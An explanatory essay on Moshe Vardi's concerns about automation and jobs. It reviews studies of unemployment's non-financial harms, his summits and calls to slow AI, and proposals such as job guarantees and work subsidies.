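Retirement can help show how much of the harm of unemployment comes from having nothing to do and how much from shame, because it changes an unemployed person's status without giving them any work. Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb studied this with German survey data in *Changing Identity* (2014). Unemployed people's life satisfaction rose substantially when they retired, even though they still had no job, no colleagues and no more challenges than before. The economists' explanation is that retired people no longer break the rule that adults should work.

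This counts against the idea that people need a job to have an identity, since "retired" seems to serve as one. But most retired people can say they have done their share, while a 25-year-old who has never worked and never will cannot. We can't learn from studies of pensioners whether that difference matters.

Andrew Clark found something similar among people of working age in *Unemployment as a Social Norm* (2003), which used seven years of British survey data. Unemployed people were less unhappy if their partner was also out of work, or if unemployment was high in their region, and the pattern was much stronger for men. If that held everywhere, mass unemployment would hurt each jobless person less than unemployment does now.

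The Austrian village of Marienthal suggests that unemployment can harm people even when almost everyone around them is also out of work. Its flax mill closed at the start of the Great Depression, and by 1932 three-quarters of the families had nobody in work. Marie Jahoda and her colleagues went to live among them. As Susskind recounts, the villagers borrowed fewer library books, dropped out of political parties and became more hostile to one another, and the men walked more slowly in the street. But they were also very poor, on relief payments that ran out, so Marienthal can't show what would happen with a decent basic income.

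Jahoda's team anticipated Vardi's remark about women by more than 90 years. They observed that the women of Marienthal were unpaid but not really workless, because they still had households to run. But housework was not enough for some of them. Hussam and colleagues quote one who longed to return to the factory, "not only for the money", and felt that someone stuck at home between four walls "isn't really alive".

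Susskind's broader objection applies to all this evidence, including the parts that favor Vardi. Researchers have measured the link between work and meaning in societies where people spend their youth preparing for work and most of their adult life doing it, until they retire. If most adults had no job, they might find meaning in whatever they did instead, as people with jobs do now. Nobody can test this today, and the change could take a long time. In South Africa, where about a third of the labor force is unemployed, Hannah Dawson and Liz Fouksman interviewed jobless people for *Labour, Laziness and Distribution* (2020). Many still believed people should work for their money and were suspicious of payments that came without a job.

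## What did he want done instead, or as well?

Vardi has called for a public debate more often than for any particular policy. Two days after the 2016 presidential election, in Rice University's *Robotic technology could hamper Trump's plan to add jobs* (2016), he said that Donald Trump's economic and labor policies must take automation into account, but he didn't say how. He was a little more specific in a GeekWire interview around the same time. At least 40 American states gave companies some form of tax credit for creating jobs, and Vardi thought the same approach could help with the changes ahead. By September 2017 he sounded less hopeful. In *Mankind is at a 'tipping point'* (Vardi, 2017), he expected the economy to change with "no simple fixes or adaptations" to soften the effects.

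### The conference and the summit

On December 5 and 6, 2016, Vardi chaired a conference at Rice on humans, machines and the future of work. A university fund paid for most of it, according to the Computing Research Association's *De Lange Conference on Humans, Machines, and the Future of Work* (2016). One question on the program, which Communications of the ACM had listed that summer, was what policies could integrate people left out of future labor markets. Vardi said at the conference that "the future of work deserves a broad conversation," according to Communications of the ACM's *Who Decides the Future of Work?*

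He got one, and several speakers rejected his starting point. Lawrence Mishel, president of the Economic Policy Institute, said that technology had little to do with stagnant wages. He blamed policies that served the wealthy, such as weakening labor standards and collective bargaining. The Harvard economist Richard Freeman called robots "more of an income problem than an employment problem", because a worker benefits from a robot doing her job if she owns the robot, but not if her boss does. On that view the remedy is to spread the ownership of machines, which would not address Vardi's worry about meaning. Freeman also asked, ten years ago, why anyone should worry about something that could be a problem in 10 or 15 years.

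The Washington summit took longer to arrange. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, recommended a grant of $69,000 for it. According to the proposal, which Kumar reproduced, the summit was meant to put the issue on the national agenda without the alarmism of the press. Vardi explained in his January 2017 slides that he had postponed it first because Washington was too busy with presidential politics in 2016, and then again in spring 2017 because of "Democrats vs Republicans".

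The summit finally took place on December 12, 2017, at a law firm's offices. Bernat and Vardi's *CRA Summit on Technology and Jobs* (2017) had limited attendance to 150 people, and Rice University's *Rice to co-host technology and jobs summit in D.C. Dec. 12* (2017) announced a week beforehand that it was full. Speakers spent the morning on the problem and the afternoon on policy. Judging by the titles in the Computing Research Association's *Summit on Technology and Jobs* (2017), four of the seven afternoon talks were about education, including "How to Robot-Proof Your Kids", and none was about replacing lost income. The association put videos and slides online. There is no sign that the participants issued a report or agreed on recommendations.

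### Six themes, one remedy

Davey went through the summit's six themes in June 2017:

| Theme | Worry | Remedy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Education and training | Truck drivers can't easily become web designers | Accessible training, and schools that teach skills for future jobs |
| Hard-hit communities | The loss of 8 million factory jobs in 30 years crippled parts of the industrial Midwest | None given |
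| Loss of middle-skill jobs | Factory workers on $25 an hour with benefits end up on $12 without | None given |
| Insecure work | By some estimates, one worker in three did gig work in 2016 | A labor market that supports these workers |
| Shared prosperity | The economy grows while jobs and incomes shrink | Growth policies that also help the middle class move up |
| Economic concentration | Big companies use their data to stay ahead, and employ few people | None given |

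Of the three remedies, only the one for shared prosperity is Vardi's own, and it is more of a goal than a policy. Davey proposed the other two without attributing them to Vardi. Vardi did say a lot about concentration, though. Detroit's three largest companies employed 1.2 million people in 1990, while Silicon Valley's three largest employed 190,000 in 2016 and were worth 23 times as much. He returned to the subject in his editorial *The winner-takes-all tech corporation* (2019).

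Training was the most popular answer at the summit, but Vardi had doubts about it. He asked ASME how many former autoworkers were now designing websites. In New York he told his audience that professional drivers generally had at most a high school education and were more likely to move to a worse job than a better one.

Vardi's own premises make the difficulty worse. Retraining moves people from jobs that machines can do to jobs that they can't, so if machines can do almost any job, there are almost no jobs left to retrain people for. Training could still help in the decades before that, while some occupations are safer than others, but only if someone can tell which. Even experts find this hard, as shown by Vardi's expectation that machines would replace drivers early and mathematicians late.

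### Slowing down

In 2016 Vardi told GeekWire that "stopping technology will be very difficult". He later decided that society should at least slow it. "My vision for AI is to 'slow down'," he said in an interview he published with the consultant Barbara Steffen (*Let's Talk AI with Moshe Y. Vardi*, 2024). The interview seems to date from late 2023, since he said that ChatGPT had appeared about a year earlier.

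He wanted people to discuss the benefits, risks and consequences of a technology before companies push it on them. Governments had regulated nuclear weapons and nuclear energy because they saw the danger at once, and he thought AI needed something similar. The regulator should employ lawyers and philosophers as well as AI experts, because "technologists don't understand enough about society". He also thought modern societies had to find a better balance between the market and the state, though he had no formula for it. Communism had been a disaster, and he blamed what he called market fundamentalism for the polarization of the United States and Britain.

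Jobs were not his main reason for any of this. He talked with Steffen about machines that might develop motives of their own, and about the harm he believes smartphones and social media have done to children. In March 2026 he told Shapira why he had signed a 2023 statement on the risk of human extinction from AI, even though extinction was not his main concern. He objected that AI companies faced "no regulation, no liability", since users waive liability by clicking through a contract, and he wanted society to have a say in where the technology goes.

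Still, a slower transition would spare many people from losing their jobs, even if the same jobs disappeared in the end. Suppose that drivers work for 40 years, that there are equal numbers of every age, and that no young people join them. If driverless trucks take over in 10 years, a quarter of the drivers will have retired by then and the rest will have lost their jobs. If it takes 30 years, three-quarters will have had time to retire.

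Vardi told his New York audience that car crashes kill 1.25 million people a year, that human error causes 95% of them, and that automated driving would end these deaths. If he is even half right, holding back driverless cars to protect drivers' jobs would lead to many preventable deaths.

Slowing automation also requires countries to hold back. Joel Mokyr, an economic historian at Northwestern University, told the Rice conference that "in a competitive world, no single polity can suppress innovation". Vardi's nuclear comparison partly answers this, because rival states did sign treaties, as he reminded Shapira. But a country loses little income by building fewer warheads, while one that gives up automation may lose business to every country that doesn't.

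### Technology that helps people do the job

With Shapira, Vardi also raised the idea of augmentation, technology that, like glasses, helps people do a task rather than doing it for them. He traces the idea of artificial intelligence to Leibniz, who wanted to augment the human mind, and Steve Jobs described the personal computer as a bicycle for the mind. Criticizing himself and his field, Vardi said computer scientists have instead concentrated on machines that replace people. He did not propose a way to make them stop, but he thinks they should ask, "Wait a minute, why are we doing it?"

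Augmentation is harder to distinguish from replacement than the example of glasses suggests. When productivity doubled in American factories, the technology augmented the workers who stayed by giving them better tools, but it left the others unemployed. Whether workers lose their jobs depends on how much more customers buy when a product becomes cheaper. If translators work twice as fast and customers order twice as many translations, no translator has to lose their job.

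The economists Anton Korinek and Megan Juelfs avoid this problem by looking at wages. *Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work* (2022) recommends that governments steer innovation towards technologies that increase the demand for labor and so raise pay. A tool that a person operates can still fail this test if it doesn't increase that demand. Korinek and Juelfs recommend such steering only while wages remain an important source of income, and like Vardi's version it depends on governments or companies passing up cheaper ways to produce things.

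### A guaranteed job

A job guarantee, in which the government promises a paid job to anyone who wants one, is the policy that best fits Vardi's view of work. He isn't known to have proposed one, but his belief that people need work as well as money suggests he would favor it.

The tax credits he mentioned to GeekWire lead in the same direction. Suppose a worker costs $40,000 a year and a machine can do the same job for $30,000. A credit of $10,000 saves the worker's job. If the machine's cost falls to $5,000, the credit has to rise to $35,000, and the government is then paying most of the wage.

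Supporters of a job guarantee argue that there is plenty of useful work that nobody now pays for, especially caring for children and old people. A job guarantee might also cost less than a basic income, because the government pays only those who take a job. At $15 an hour, full-time work pays $31,200 a year. If the share of American adults with a job fell from about 59% to 50%, as in the headlines about Vardi's forecast, roughly 24 million more people would be out of work, and employing them all at that wage would cost about $760 billion a year. Supervisors, materials and people who left worse jobs to join would add to the cost.

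Austria's public employment service has tried a small version in Marienthal, the village that Jahoda's team made famous. From 2020 it offered a job to every resident who had been out of work for more than a year. Maximilian Kasy and Lukas Lehner randomly assigned people to start either at once or a few months later, and compared the two groups in *Employing the Unemployed of Marienthal* (2023). Those already in work had higher incomes, more structure in their day and more social contact, and felt more valued, though their physical health was no better. But the comparison covered only about 60 people. Because those in work gained money as well as a job, the study also provides less evidence than the experiment with refugees about what work adds to cash.

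Critics usually object that public job programs don't lead to regular jobs. David Card, Jochen Kluve and Andrea Weber reviewed more than 200 evaluations of employment programs in *What Works?* (2018), and found that public job creation did little or nothing to help people find regular work later, and sometimes made it less likely. That objection would hardly matter in the future Vardi fears, because there would be few regular jobs to find.

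A more serious problem would be that machines could do the guaranteed jobs too. A man who sweeps a street that a robot could sweep for a tenth of the cost may enjoy the company of the other sweepers, but he will probably know that nobody needs him to do it. Korinek and Juelfs expect some "nostalgic jobs" to survive, in which employers hire people only because they are human, perhaps to visit lonely pensioners. Nobody knows whether there would be enough of these jobs for everyone.

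A job guarantee can also turn into an obligation to work. Once a government offers everybody a job, it may be tempted to stop supporting people who refuse one, including those caring for a relative.

### When should a state encourage work?

Korinek and Juelfs model this question with a planner who can assign work and income to everyone and wants the greatest total welfare. If people work only for money, the planner weighs what each person produces against the leisure they give up. As machines produce more, the planner lets the least productive workers stop first, and eventually everyone stops. All receive the same income.

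The economists then consider what else people get from work, such as identity, structure and meaning. For some people, these benefits make the first hour of work worth more than the hour of leisure it replaces. Those people should keep working however rich society becomes, even if they produce nothing useful. This alone doesn't justify a subsidy, since people who like working can choose to do it while living on a basic income.

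The state has a reason to intervene when people's own choices go wrong, which can happen in two ways. Work may benefit others, for example by creating social ties or keeping politics stable. It may also benefit the workers themselves in ways they fail to see, as with someone who drifts through lonely days and would be happier in a job. In money terms, the best subsidy for an extra hour of work is:

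subsidy = benefit to others + (real benefit to the worker − benefit the worker expects)

Suppose that an hour of a man's work is worth $3 to other people and, apart from pay, gives him $5 worth of structure and company, of which he expects only $1. The subsidy should be $7, which is the $3 benefit to others plus the $4 benefit he doesn't expect. If the sum is negative, for instance because people clog the roads when commuting or work mainly to outdo their neighbors, the state should tax work instead.

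Vardi's fears fit this scheme well. Unrest among the jobless harms others, and the men he describes playing video games may be underrating what a job would do for them. But the refugees who had tried working did not underrate it, since most of them were willing to continue without pay. Their willingness is a good reason to offer people jobs, and perhaps to let them try one, but a poor reason to make their income depend on working.

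Korinek and Juelfs think that in the long run society should get these benefits from something other than work. People disagree about what is good about work, so a work requirement lets some of them impose their values on the rest. There may also be more direct ways to provide friendship, structure or political stability. They point to retired people, who have customs and institutions to support them and a story about having earned their rest. Korinek and Juelfs want policymakers to tell a similar story about humanity, which could retire once machines take over its economic tasks.

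They call this a conjecture, and their model can't test it, because in the model meaning comes only from work. They also admit that it may take a new generation to embrace such a life, because parents have long taught their children that hard work is a virtue. In the meantime, they think it may be worth supporting jobs for people who want them, so long as nobody has to take one to receive an income.
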